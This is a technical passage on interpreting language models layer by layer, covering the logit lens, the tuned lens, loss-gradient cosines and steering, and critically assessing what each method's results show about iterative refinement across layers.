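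They also trained networks that reuse one block's weights from the fifth block of each stage onwards. At first this made the activations explode and the network overfit, but giving each repetition its own normalization settings helped. The shared 110-layer network had an error of 6.62% on CIFAR-10, against 6.99% for an ordinary 38-layer network of the same size and 6.13% for the unshared 110-layer network, which has three times as many weights. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, it did slightly worse than the 38-layer network (29.94% against 29.66%). Repeating one function seems to reproduce only part of what separate later blocks compute.

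### The same test on a language model

Belrose and colleagues, who introduced the tuned lens (a learned decoder for each layer), repeated the cosine measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. They define the loss R as the final classifier followed by the loss function, so the gradient is ∇R. Over about 16 million tokens of text, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer, but its magnitude never exceeded 0.05.

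For comparison, they drew 250 random vectors with 8,388,608 dimensions. The 5th percentile of the cosines between pairs of them was −0.0006, and almost all the real cosines were below that. This is about what theory predicts, since cosines between random vectors in n dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√n, here 0.00035. But real updates are less evenly spread. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) reports that updates in a set of smaller models lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. If the vectors in Pythia effectively varied in only 1,000 dimensions, chance cosines of about 0.03 would be normal. The fact that the real cosines are consistently negative is therefore better evidence than their size.

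Each cosine covers an entire passage, because the figure of 8,388,608 is the width of the stream, 4,096, times a sequence length of 2,048 tokens. If the cosine for a single token averaged −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 42% of tokens would have an update pointing towards higher loss, yet an average over 2,048 independent tokens would almost never be positive. The result therefore supports a tendency towards lower loss in every layer, but doesn't show that every layer improves most individual predictions.

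A cosine of 0.05 also means that only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest is perpendicular to it and, to first order, has no effect on the readout's loss. The rest could still be refinement, because the true next token is often unpredictable, and an update towards a sensible spread of options won't point straight at whichever token happened to come next. An update with a small cosine can also lower the loss a lot if the gradient is steep. But nearly all of each update could instead be storing sub-results or information for later positions, and the cosine would be the same.

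### Loss measured directly

One can also compute the readout's loss after every layer, which requires no gradients. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers and colleagues did this for GPT-2 XL as it predicted the last word of each of 330 English idioms. The median loss on the correct word fell almost monotonically over the 48 layers, whether the model's final answer was right or wrong. For correct completions, layers 20 to 38 contributed most to the fall.

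Progress is less smooth in individual cases than in the median. After "every cloud has a silver", the top token was "fish" from layer 6 to layer 22 and "lining" from layer 23 on. After "pie in the", the top token went through "midst", "pudding", "mouth" and "pie" before reaching "sky" at layer 38. The median loss can fall while the top token for a particular prompt stays the same for many layers, and some of these tokens seem to be associations with words in the prompt more than early estimates of the ending.

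Brothers and colleagues also propose that how quickly the readout settles indicates how certain the model is. Correct and incorrect completions do separate along the layers, but their main result comes from the last layer alone. The final loss on the model's own top token averaged 0.43 for correct answers and 1.91 for incorrect ones, and it ranks a random correct answer as more certain than a random incorrect one 92% of the time. This loss measures only the confidence of the finished output, so it provides little evidence about the middle layers. Brothers and colleagues note that it also misses confident errors.

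A much stronger claim about progress through the layers comes from He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They find that every layer contributes equally to prediction, in transformers and in other designs such as Mamba and RWKV. For each layer, they fit a linear regression from the middle-layer vector to the next token's index, its number in the vocabulary list. The prediction residual is the fraction of variance that the regression leaves unexplained. From one layer to the next, it shrinks by a constant factor ρ:

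residual at layer l ≈ ρ^(l−1) × residual at layer 1.

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, and the correlations with depth run from −0.983 to −0.997. The fit is impressive, but the measure is odd because a prediction of 5,000 for token 5,001 is almost perfect even if the two tokens have nothing in common. The numbering isn't entirely arbitrary, since the usual method of building a vocabulary gives common word pieces lower numbers. He and Su suspect that this is why the law appears with their measure and not with alternatives. By default, they also used whichever of eight text collections gave the strongest correlation for each model.

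The improvement is also small. For GPT-1, ρ is 0.993, so the unexplained variance falls by only about 7% over the model's 12 layers. He and Su fit a new regression at every layer, so the law describes what a reader can extract from each layer (claim 1), and equal steps under the law need not be equal reductions in loss. GPT-2 XL's idiom completions suggest that they aren't, since most of the improvement there occurs in layers 20 to 38.

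### Newer models

Recent work has studied the geometry of the updates more than the loss gradient. In the language models that Liu and colleagues studied, the first and last layers rotate the residual stream by nearly 90 degrees, far more than the middle layers do. The first-order expansion is therefore more reliable in the middle layers than in the first and last ones.

Csordás and colleagues measure the cosine between each update and the stream itself. If features are orthogonal to one another, a positive cosine means that the layer strengthens a feature already present, a negative one that it erases a feature, and zero that it writes something new. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) found that updates were roughly orthogonal to the stream at all depths in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion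 parameters. This isn't strong evidence for or against refinement, because the correction for an estimate's error will also be nearly orthogonal to the whole vector when the error is small compared with that vector.

Their other results fit gradual improvement better. With a trained decoder at each layer, the top token matched the model's final choice at about 20% of positions at the start and 35% by the end of the first phase, which covers roughly a fifth of the layers. A long middle phase then narrows the candidates, and a short final phase converts the chosen candidate into the format of the unembedding. Most of the extra layers in deeper models belong to the middle phase, which grew by 0.89 layers for every layer added in Qwen2.5 and 0.62 in OLMo2. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that extra depth goes mainly into choosing among candidates. They did not test whether the later layers use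 the earlier candidates to make that choice.

### Lower loss without a better guess

Some updates reduce the readout's loss without improving any guess about the text. The stream starts as the embedding of the current token, and Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) found in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* that it switches from resembling the input to resembling the output only deep in the network. An early layer could therefore reduce the loss by erasing the current token from the stream. In the three-token example, if A is the current token, shrinking the stream from (2, 0) to (1, 0) lowers the loss on B from 2.14 to 1.41, even though the update contains no evidence for B. Raising the probability of common words has a similar effect, and Gupta and colleagues found these words at the top of early readouts.

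Computing a sub-result can also lower the loss. Suppose a model is evaluating (4 + 17) * 2, and its readout at first gives a probability of 0.98 to ordinary words and 0.01 each to "21" and "42". A middle layer then writes 21. Number tokens tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so this raises "42" a little too, and the readout becomes 0.35 for words, 0.60 for "21" and 0.05 for "42". The loss on the correct answer falls from 4.6 to 3.0, and the update has a negative inner product with ∇R, even though the layer has computed only an intermediate result.

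The difference would show up at the next step. Along the direction that separates 21 from other numbers, ∇R now favours weakening the 21, because "21" is taking probability from "42". If a later layer doubles the stored value, ∇V favours keeping it. On the successive-estimates reading, the 21 is an error for later layers to remove, so weakening it in advance should do no harm.

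## Decoding middle layers with the network's own output matrix

The logit lens decodes a middle layer with the network's own output step. With W for the unembedding and Norm for the final normalization, its formula is

logit lens(h(l)) = W · Norm(h(l)).

Decoding a middle layer with the network's own output matrix gives the logits that the network would output if every remaining update were zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes this as zero ablation of the attention and MLP halves of every later layer.

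This works for networks like GPT-2, which never normalize the stream itself before the output step. Some designs normalize the stream after every addition, so a layer that adds nothing still rescales the vector. The chess-playing network in that paper has this design, and the paper's version of the lens sets the later updates to zero but keeps the later normalizations.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for non-experts, describes the lens as showing what the model would choose if it "had to commit to a prediction right now". This wording is slightly misleading because GPT-2's training scored only the output of the last layer. A network trained to predict at layer 12 would learn to have an answer in the output format by then.

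### The first observations on GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at every position for every second layer. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave shallow guesses, which were words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses. Some positions skipped some of these phases. After "an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" before it became the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it changed from "million" to a comma, although the text continues with "billion".

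Besides the top token, nostalgebraist used two measures of progress. One was the rank of the model's final choice in a middle layer's readout, which in most cases was already high by the middle of the network. The other was the KL divergence between the final distribution and the readout, which takes the whole vocabulary into account. The two measures can disagree, since a readout that ranks the final choice second with a probability of 1% scores well on rank but badly on KL divergence.

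GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so decoding the stream before the first layer gives back roughly the input token. After one layer, that token was almost never ranked first, so it seemed to vanish at once. In a later correction to the post, nostalgebraist reported that the jump after the first layer was much smaller when measured from the input instead of the output, and that the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands. The average rank is about 25,000, so traces of the input remained.

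Rare words may stay the most visible when the layers are decoded. In a passage about two meanings of "plasma", the first "plasma" stayed clearly visible through the layers at its own position. Later in the passage, where the model had to repeat the word, "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers. The network had a usable copy at the earlier position all along but retrieved it late, so the word's low rank in the middle layers at the later position was a poor guide to the information available to the network.

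### How the readout goes wrong

As with other ablations, zero may not be a neutral value here, because the later updates may have a nonzero mean, as Belrose and colleagues point out. The three-token network has unembedding vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0). If the stream at a middle layer is (1, 2.5) and the later layers add (0, −2) on every prompt, the lens gives B a probability of 0.80 and A 0.18. With the constant included, the stream is (1, 0.5), and A leads with 0.57 to B's 0.35. The lens would give B too high a probability on every prompt, because it leaves out a correction that the later layers always make. Adding the average of the missing updates before decoding would remove this error.

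The lens also relies on claim 4, that all layers share one format. However, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that only the last layers have to align with the unembedding. If evidence for B lies along A's direction until a late layer moves it, the lens will show A until then.

Belrose and colleagues looked for such changes in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrices of different layers. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies across texts and which coordinates vary together. Matrices from layers farther apart were less alike, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from the ones before it. Either a changing coordinate system or layers that add new information along unused directions would produce this pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that old information has moved.

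A few very large coordinates can also distort the readout. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two coordinates, which researchers call rogue dimensions, that vary so much that they dominate the covariance. Because a logit is a sum over coordinates, one very large value can outweigh the evidence in all the others, unless the unembedding has tiny entries for that coordinate or a later layer cancels the value first. Training encourages the network to finish this cancellation by the last layer, but not to do it any earlier.

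The final normalization makes a few very large coordinates shrink all the others. It divides the vector by the typical size (the root mean square) of its coordinates, after subtracting their mean in some models. Suppose a stream has 1,600 coordinates of size 1, and two of them grow to 100. The typical size rises from 1 to 3.7, so the other 1,598 coordinates become 3.7 times smaller. If a token's lead of 2 in logits came from those coordinates, it falls to 0.54, and the token is now 1.7 times as probable as its rival instead of 7.4 times, even though the evidence for the two tokens hasn't changed. When a later layer removes the outliers, the readout becomes confident again, which an observer could easily mistake for a decision.

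After dividing, the normalization applies a learned scale and shift, which training fitted only to last-layer vectors. Belrose and colleagues apply the full normalization, whereas nostalgebraist left out the learned scale and shift. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the lens as the unembedding alone in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Leaving out a uniform rescaling preserves the ranking of tokens but changes their probabilities, so KL divergences from different versions of the lens aren't directly comparable.

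### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

GPT-2 turned out to be a favourable case. On a passage from the abstract of the original transformer paper, Belrose and colleagues found no plausible predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers, before layer 21. In 2021 nostalgebraist had already noticed the problem in this family of models and tried keeping the last layer in the decoder:

W · Norm(h(l) + F(h(l))), with F the function of the last layer.

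This helped only partly. The last layer may do some of the conversion into the output format, but it is hard to say how much, because here it receives a vector that it would never receive in an ordinary run.

In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the top decoded token was often the input token in more than half the layers. This is probably because the token's own embedding still dominates the stream, which decodes to the input token in any model that uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding. It is less likely that these layers hold estimates of the output, since the model would then be predicting that nearly every word repeats.

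Belrose and colleagues also measured whether the lens systematically favours some tokens. For each token v, they averaged the lens's probability over a large body of text and compared this average, q(v), with the average p(v) from the final distribution. Averaging cancels errors that raise a token's probability on some prompts and lower it on others, leaving only the systematic error. They define a layer's bias as KL(p‖q), given here in bits (logarithms to base 2).

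For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits, which means the lens gives tokens drawn from p too little probability by a factor of 16 to 32 (as a geometric average). By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B had a bias of only 0.0068 bits relative to each other, though the models differ in size by a factor of 75. This is a strict standard of comparison, since any two models trained on the same text will learn almost the same token frequencies.

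A more forgiving comparison is with a decoder that gives every token the same probability. Its bias is log₂(50,257), or 15.6 bits, minus the entropy of p. From the Wikipedia token frequencies that Gupta and colleagues report, this entropy is at most about 12 bits, so the bias is roughly 4 bits or more. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens therefore gets the overall token frequencies about as wrong as this decoder does.

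### Should an estimate change predictably?

Belrose and colleagues conclude from the bias that one can't interpret the logit lens trajectory as a belief that responds to new evidence. Their argument comes from probability theory. If a rational agent expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already be more confident today. Formally,

E[next estimate | current estimate] = current estimate,

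which is called the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses it to test the written reasoning steps of language models, where a violation means that the direction of the next change is predictable from the prior belief.

Anyone who sells bets at odds that break this rule can lose money. Suppose the lens at some layer gives "the" an average probability of 1%, but "the" makes up 4% of the text. Tickets that pay $1 if the next token is "the" are priced at the lens's probabilities. A gambler who buys one for every token spends one cent per ticket on average and gets back four, without knowing anything about any particular prompt.

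The bias measure tests only part of the martingale property. Suppose a lens gives "the" a probability of 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the rest, while the network's final output gives 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. Both averages are 0.5, so there is no bias, but the current estimate still predicts which way it will move. A decoder that ignored the text and always gave the token frequencies would satisfy the full property but be almost useless. Low bias is therefore weak evidence that a layer holds a good estimate.

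The rule is about new evidence, while later layers mostly do more computing on the same text. This difference is only a weak reason not to apply the rule to a layer, because a reasoner with limited computing time should still correct an error whose direction it knows. A better reason is that training scores only the final output. A constant offset in the middle of the network doesn't affect the score if later layers always remove it, just as a thermometer that reads three degrees high still tracks the temperature. The argument is therefore a reason not to take the lens's probabilities as the network's own estimates. It doesn't show that the layer holds no estimate, since a decoder that corrected for the offset might find one.

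Researchers still use the readouts as beliefs. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Trajectory Energy*, measure how much the readout changes from each layer to the next, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. If a layer changes the logits by a small amount δ, then

divergence ≈ Var(δ)/8,

where the variance gives each token its current probability as its weight. A layer that raises all common words by the same amount on every prompt thus counts as revising a belief, although it contributes nothing specific to the prompt.

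The measure is still useful. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read solutions to problems graded by difficulty, the change in the middle layers correlated with difficulty on all four problem sets, at 0.33 to 0.66. Ying and colleagues left out the last layers partly because disrupting a solution's text raised the measure there, even though the problem was no harder. These correlations don't settle how to interpret the readouts, because a statistic can separate hard inputs from easy ones even if its components aren't beliefs.

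### Early readouts and common words

Gupta and colleagues studied the contents of early readouts in the most detail. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs off at random points, ran four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on them, and sorted each layer's top token by how common it is. In Pythia-6.9B, the top token after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% for the model's final choices. By the last layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of these common early tokens. The early token was rarely outside the thousand most common, and when it was, the model nearly always replaced it.

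Gupta and colleagues interpret the common words as statistical guesses, arguing that with little context available, the best strategy is to guess the words that occur most often. But they used the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer to match the final distribution. When they applied the logit lens to the same models, the early top tokens came mostly from outside the thousand most common. They attribute this to the logit lens's inability to decode early layers. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the early layers do not encode a guess of common words in the format that the output step uses.

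The tuned lens would show common words in early layers even if those layers contained no estimate of the output. It is trained to minimize the KL divergence to the final distribution, so if it could extract nothing from a layer, it would do best by always outputting the average final distribution, which closely follows token frequency. Gupta and colleagues checked for such a bias and found that the tuned lens gave each token about the same average probability in early layers as the final layer did. But a decoder that always output the token frequencies would pass this check perfectly. They also argue that an artefact of the training loss would appear at every layer, whereas common words dominate only in early ones. But a decoder needs to fall back on frequencies only where it can extract little else from the layer, so an artefact would fit this pattern too.

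Their strongest check was to retrain the tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. In early layers, "the" was still the second most frequent top token. But the decoder may not be able to learn about each token separately, which weakens this result as evidence that the layer itself holds the guess. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single direction in the unembedding encodes token frequency in all the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models examined. A decoder that moves along this direction to fit other common tokens, such as "and" and the comma, will also raise "the", even if "the" barely counts in the loss.

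Still, the first-layer readouts contain some information about the text. "The" makes up 4–5% of Wikipedia tokens, and always guessing the most common token would probably match the network's final choice less than 10% of the time. The common tokens in the first-layer readouts matched it about 20% of the time. The current word alone may explain the difference, since "the" is much more likely after "of" than after "a".

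The same default to common words complicates another of their findings. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", that word first ranked top around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier words need less computation. That may be true, but a readout that starts with common words will also be right early whenever the answer is common.

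Models do fall back on frequency in their final outputs. Liu, Arora and colleagues measured how far the last-layer vector points along the frequency direction. In Llama models, this component fell as a passage went on, stayed high when they shuffled the tokens, and jumped back up when they switched to an unrelated article. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, shrinking it to 65% of its value reduced errors on school maths problems by 14%, whereas changes of the same size along a random direction only hurt performance. The component therefore affects the answers, but they defined it only for the final state, and their results don't show whether early layers already contain it.

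In some models, the output step itself makes common words more likely. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, removed the learned shift from GPT-2's final normalization. In the smallest GPT-2, this raised the KL divergence between the corpus word frequencies and the model's average prediction from 0.14 to 0.83. A logit lens that includes this shift adds the same push towards common words at every layer, whatever the stream contains. In the largest GPT-2, the divergence rose only to 0.17, so that model's word frequencies must come mainly from elsewhere.

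One possible source is a constant part of the stream. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the average state of a single-layer model decodes to the most common function words and punctuation, while the average embedding decodes to entirely different tokens. Adding a separate learned bias to the decoder barely shrank this average state. Training had therefore built a default prediction into the state. This default is in one sense a guess, but it can't be a response to the text because it is the same on every prompt.

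For early layers of deep models, the by-product explanation seems better, because the common words appear with a decoder trained to match the output and mostly disappear with the network's own output step. Showing that they are guesses in the sense of claim 5 would require changing the early frequency component and checking whether later updates compensate. Gupta and colleagues came closest to this test. They took the vector at the last position while Pythia-6.9B was classifying the sentiment of a text, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. After an early transplant, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but after a late one it answered "positive" or "negative". The later layers evidently didn't need the original early vector. But early readouts on both tasks probably favour much the same common words, and if so, the transplant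 barely changed the supposed guess.

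## Decoders trained to match the final output

The logit lens can fail on a layer that contains a good prediction, because the prediction may be in a different format from the output's. Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to fix this. It passes the layer's vector through a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) before applying the network's own output step:

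tuned lens(h(l)) = W · Norm(M(l) h(l) + b(l)).

Each layer has its own M and b, while W and the rest of the network stay fixed. The constant b can account for what the later layers add on every prompt, and M can undo changes of format, such as when evidence for one token lies along another token's direction.

For the largest GPT-2, M has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million. Training a separate unembedding for each layer would require 80 million entries per layer, and Belrose and colleagues found that such decoders took longer to train and often predicted worse. They start from the logit lens, with M as the identity matrix, and train for 250 steps on about 65 million tokens.

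### Why the target is the network's own output

Training minimizes KL(p‖q), averaged over a large body of text, where p is the final distribution and q is the readout. It does not use the true next token. A decoder trained on true next tokens would measure how much information a layer contains about the text, and it could use information that the network does not use. At the last layer, it might even predict the next token better than the network does. When the target is the final distribution, no decoder can do better at the last layer than the identity map.

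Training a decoder to match the final output keeps it from learning anything the complete network doesn't know, but it may still learn to do some of the later layers' work. The target at layer 5 includes everything that layers 6 onwards contribute, so training rewards the decoder for reproducing as much of that contribution as an affine map can. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which reports middle-layer readouts closer to the truth than the final output, states that the lens "cannot learn information beyond what the model has already computed". This is true only if "already computed" includes the work of layers after the one being decoded.

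### Results by depth

Belrose and colleagues measured how well the readouts predict real text using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the decoder is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell with depth. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave plausible predictions many layers earlier than the logit lens.

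The tuned lens was also much less biased towards particular tokens than the logit lens, but its training nearly guarantees this. If the decoder could add a separate constant to each token's logit, minimizing the KL divergence would make its average probability for each token exactly match that of the final output. This is because the derivative with respect to the constant for token v is the average of q(v) − p(v), where q is the decoder's distribution and p is the final output's, and this derivative is zero at the minimum. The tuned lens has fewer free constants than there are tokens, so its match is only approximate. Its low bias is therefore more a property of the decoder than of the layer.

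The layer at which the readout settles is more informative. Belrose and colleagues compared each example's prediction depth, the layer after which the top answer stops changing, with the training step after which the model's final answer to that example stopped changing. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the examples in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. On eleven tasks with Pythia 12B, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66, and the tuned lens had a higher correlation than the logit lens on eight of them. Examples that the model learned late in training also tend to settle late in the network. Either reading can explain this, since a harder example might need more rounds of correction or more stages of computation.

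### One decoder for several layers

Falling perplexity is also limited evidence that the network refines a prediction. Blaine, a commenter on the LessWrong post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, pointed out that perplexity should fall in any network, because each layer uses the previous layer's features to compute more useful ones. An image classifier might detect lines, then curves, then eyes, then faces. Separate decoders would predict the class better at each successive layer, even though the line detectors don't estimate the class. Blaine argued that showing refinement would require a single decoder that works at every layer.

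Belrose and colleagues had tested something close to this in Pythia 12B. They applied the decoder trained for one layer to another layer and measured how much its loss rose above its loss on its own layer, which they call the transfer penalty. The penalty was low for nearby layers and tended to grow with distance. It also tended to be lower when the two layers had more similar covariance matrices, meaning that their coordinates varied in similar ways (rank correlation −0.78). Decoders transferred worse from layers with the rogue dimensions to layers without them than in the other direction.

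Residual connections make some of this transfer automatic. If an update is small compared with the residual stream, a decoder moved one layer later receives almost the same vector and gives almost the same prediction, whatever the update's function. A low penalty therefore shows that the layer left the old information in place, but not that it improved the prediction.

The sign of the penalty is more informative. Suppose a decoder has a loss of 4.0 on its own layer, and a new decoder trained for the next layer has a loss of 3.8. If the old decoder scores 3.9 on the next layer, the penalty is −0.1, and the old decoder captures half of the improvement. If it scores 4.1, the penalty is +0.1, and it captures none. If layers refined their estimates in a fixed format, moving a decoder to a later layer should therefore give a negative penalty. Belrose and colleagues report that the loss usually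 increases modestly when a decoder is moved to a nearby layer, which suggests that much of what each layer contributes is not in the previous layer's format.

The transfer results therefore do not meet Blaine's standard, and Blaine called them suggestive but not compelling. The standard matches claim 4, that all layers keep the estimate in one format, but it is a poor test of claim 5, that later layers take the estimate as input and correct it. Each layer could correct the previous layer's estimate while slightly changing its format, and no single decoder would then work for every layer. Conversely, the correcting and converting layers of the three-token network both keep a fixed format, but the converting layer corrects nothing.

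Formats seem stable under further training. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and used its maps on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA. On general text, the transferred lens had a KL divergence at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. The two lenses did not differ significantly on a set of chat conversations.

### Whether the network uses the same directions

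A trained decoder can rely on patterns in the stream that merely accompany the answer and that the network never uses. Belrose and colleagues checked for this with a method they call causal basis extraction, which has three steps:

1. Find the direction in the stream whose ablation changes the lens's output most. They use mean ablation and measure the change by KL divergence, which they call the direction's influence.
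2. Find the most influential direction at right angles to those already found, and repeat.
3. Ablate each direction in the network itself, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much the final distribution changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the network was 0.89. No direction tested strongly affected the lens but hardly affected the network, which is good evidence that the lens at that layer does not depend on irrelevant patterns. The network was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits. This may be because the ablation applied to every token position at once, and later attention layers can carry its effects from one position to another, which a decoder working on a single position can't do.

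Influence measures only the size of a change, and two outputs could change by equal amounts in opposite ways. Belrose and colleagues therefore also measured stimulus-response alignment. At one token position, they replaced the part of the stream spanned by the ten most influential directions with the same part from another prompt. The stimulus is the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities, and the response is the change in the network's final log-probabilities. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the two, weighted so that rare tokens count for little. It is 1 if the response is proportional to the stimulus, and 0 if they are unrelated. In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

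However, a cosine ignores the size of a change, which is needed to tell whether later layers correct an estimate or pass it on. Suppose the replacement lowers a token's log-probability by 2 in the lens. If the final output also falls by 2, the later layers have kept the change. If it falls by 0.2, they have undone nine tenths of it, as expected under claim 5 for a false estimate. The alignment could be 1 in both cases. Reporting the ratio of response to stimulus alongside the cosine would have made this a test of refinement.

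### A decoder that finishes the computation

The main objection to decoders trained to match the final output is that they may compute the answer themselves. Their estimates will approach the final answer whenever it is linearly predictable from the residual stream, even if the network has not computed it yet.

The three-token network from the opening section gives an exact case. Its converting layer, which turns the amount of A in the stream into the same amount of B, is linear, so a tuned lens can copy it:

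M = [0 0; 1 1], b = (0, 0), which maps (2, 0) to (0, 2).

The readout before the last layer then favours B instead of A and matches the final distribution exactly. The readouts no longer show A, and they show the answer one layer before the network produces it. The causal tests would not reveal this problem, because the lens has become a copy of the remaining layer. Ablating the first coordinate changes the outputs of the lens and the network equally, and the stimulus-response alignment is 1.

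The same thing can happen with arithmetic. Suppose a layer holds the magnitudes x = 4 and y = 17 but has not added them, and the unembedding vectors of number tokens encode n and n². A decoder can then give each number n the logit

(x + y) · n − n²/2,

which is linear in x and y and peaks at n = x + y, or 21. Doubling the first term makes it peak at 42. On prompts of the form (x + y) * 2, an affine decoder could therefore go straight from the inputs to the answer, and an observer would never see the 21. It couldn't do this if the multiplier varied from prompt to prompt, because products of two variables are not linear.

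Barez and colleagues argue in their survey that the tuned lens indicates what the model will probably predict, and that its learned maps may hide the model's intermediate steps. They cite evidence that the tuned lens skips these steps more than the logit lens does.

How serious this problem is depends on the training data. Belrose and colleagues train one map per layer on general text, so the same few million parameters have to work for grammar, names, code and other text. Such a map is unlikely to learn a special routine for doubling sums, but it could easily learn common associations, such as which word usually follows another. A decoder trained only on arithmetic prompts has much more opportunity to learn the arithmetic.

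Small variations in the tuned lens's readout can also reflect information that has little to do with the model's final answer. *What do your logits know?* asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions about pictures and recorded the lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at each layer. Simple classifiers could recover much of the information about the object being asked about from those scores alone, including properties that the question hadn't mentioned.

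### Earlier answers and usable answers

Later work has compared the tuned lens with other decoders, and the results depend a good deal on what the comparison measures. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) gave a 12-layer model the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completed with "worst", and decoded each layer's updates separately. The logit lens first showed relevant words at layer 9, while the tuned lens showed "worst" among the top tokens of an update at layer 3 and "opposite" at layer 5.

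The gain of six layers can't be attributed to the tuned lens alone, because Oskin decoded the logit-lens column at the final position and the tuned-lens column at whichever position gave the most relevant words. The layer-3 evidence is also thin, since the other tokens listed with "worst" were "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration". The token "opposite" would be a sensible step towards predicting the next word, though it is not itself a guess at that word, so a tuned lens does not always hide intermediate steps.

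Oskin also counted how many of the model's MLP units wrote something that decodes to a recognisable category of words. The logit lens could decode 38.7% of the units, and at least one of the two lenses could decode 65.3%. A change of format therefore explains much, but not all, of the logit lens's failure in this model.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) studied at which layers one can change a model's answer by steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream to make a chosen output more likely. The direction was the average stream on prompts with the target answer minus the average on other prompts. For each lens, Billa steered the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B at the layer where that lens decoded the correct answer most often. The table gives the effect of steering there as a percentage of the effect at the best layer.

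| Task | Layer chosen by the logit lens | Layer chosen by the tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% |
| Sequences, such as days of the week | 100% | 47% |
| Word changes, such as plurals | 99.7% | 88% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% |

The logit lens was the better guide on four of five tasks. Billa's explanation is that steering acts through the network's own output step, which the logit lens applies unchanged, whereas the tuned lens adds a correction that the network doesn't have. Some of the percentages may be unreliable because Billa had only three prompts with the target answer for analogies and four for word changes. But a separate result supports the same conclusion. A trained classifier separated the answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, even though steering had no effect in the early layers.

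Billa also trained a small nonlinear decoder to predict the correct answers. On sequences, it found the answer for more than half of the prompts from layer 1, while the logit lens didn't reach 10% until layer 19. Across the tasks, the answer first appeared two to five layers earlier with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, which closed only part of the gap between the logit lens and the nonlinear decoder. Billa concludes that early layers contain the answer in a nonlinear form. But the decoder may have learned the sequences itself, because for "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," it needs only to find "Wednesday" in the stream and map it to "Thursday".

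Some directions change what a network does without containing a decodable answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to the stream. The tuned lens should have helped if these vectors contained answers in an unfamiliar format, but in all six models, fewer than 6% of the tokens that either lens decoded from them were related to the correct output. The vectors may work more like instructions to later layers, which would fit the staged-computation reading, although a nonlinear decoder might still find answers in them.

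### Images and recurrent models

Many vision-language models turn patches of an image into vectors and feed them to a language model as if they were tokens. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses for four combinations of language model and image encoder. They asked an AI judge whether any of the top five decoded words described the patch or something related to it. In one combination, the share of patches with such a word rose from 7.1% with the logit lens to 8.9% with the tuned lens. The share fell in the other three. The largest drop, from 34.3% to 25.2%, was in the combination where the logit lens had worked best.

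The information was in the stream. When Krojer and colleagues compared the same vectors with a store of middle-layer vectors from ordinary sentences, 62% to 77% of the patches had a fitting description. The tuned lens probably missed it because it is trained to match the network's next-token prediction at each position. These models received a training signal only for their predictions of the caption's words, not for their predictions at image patches, so matching the latter gives the lens no reason to describe the patch. The failure shows that the training target limits what the lens can find, though it leaves open how well the lens works on text.

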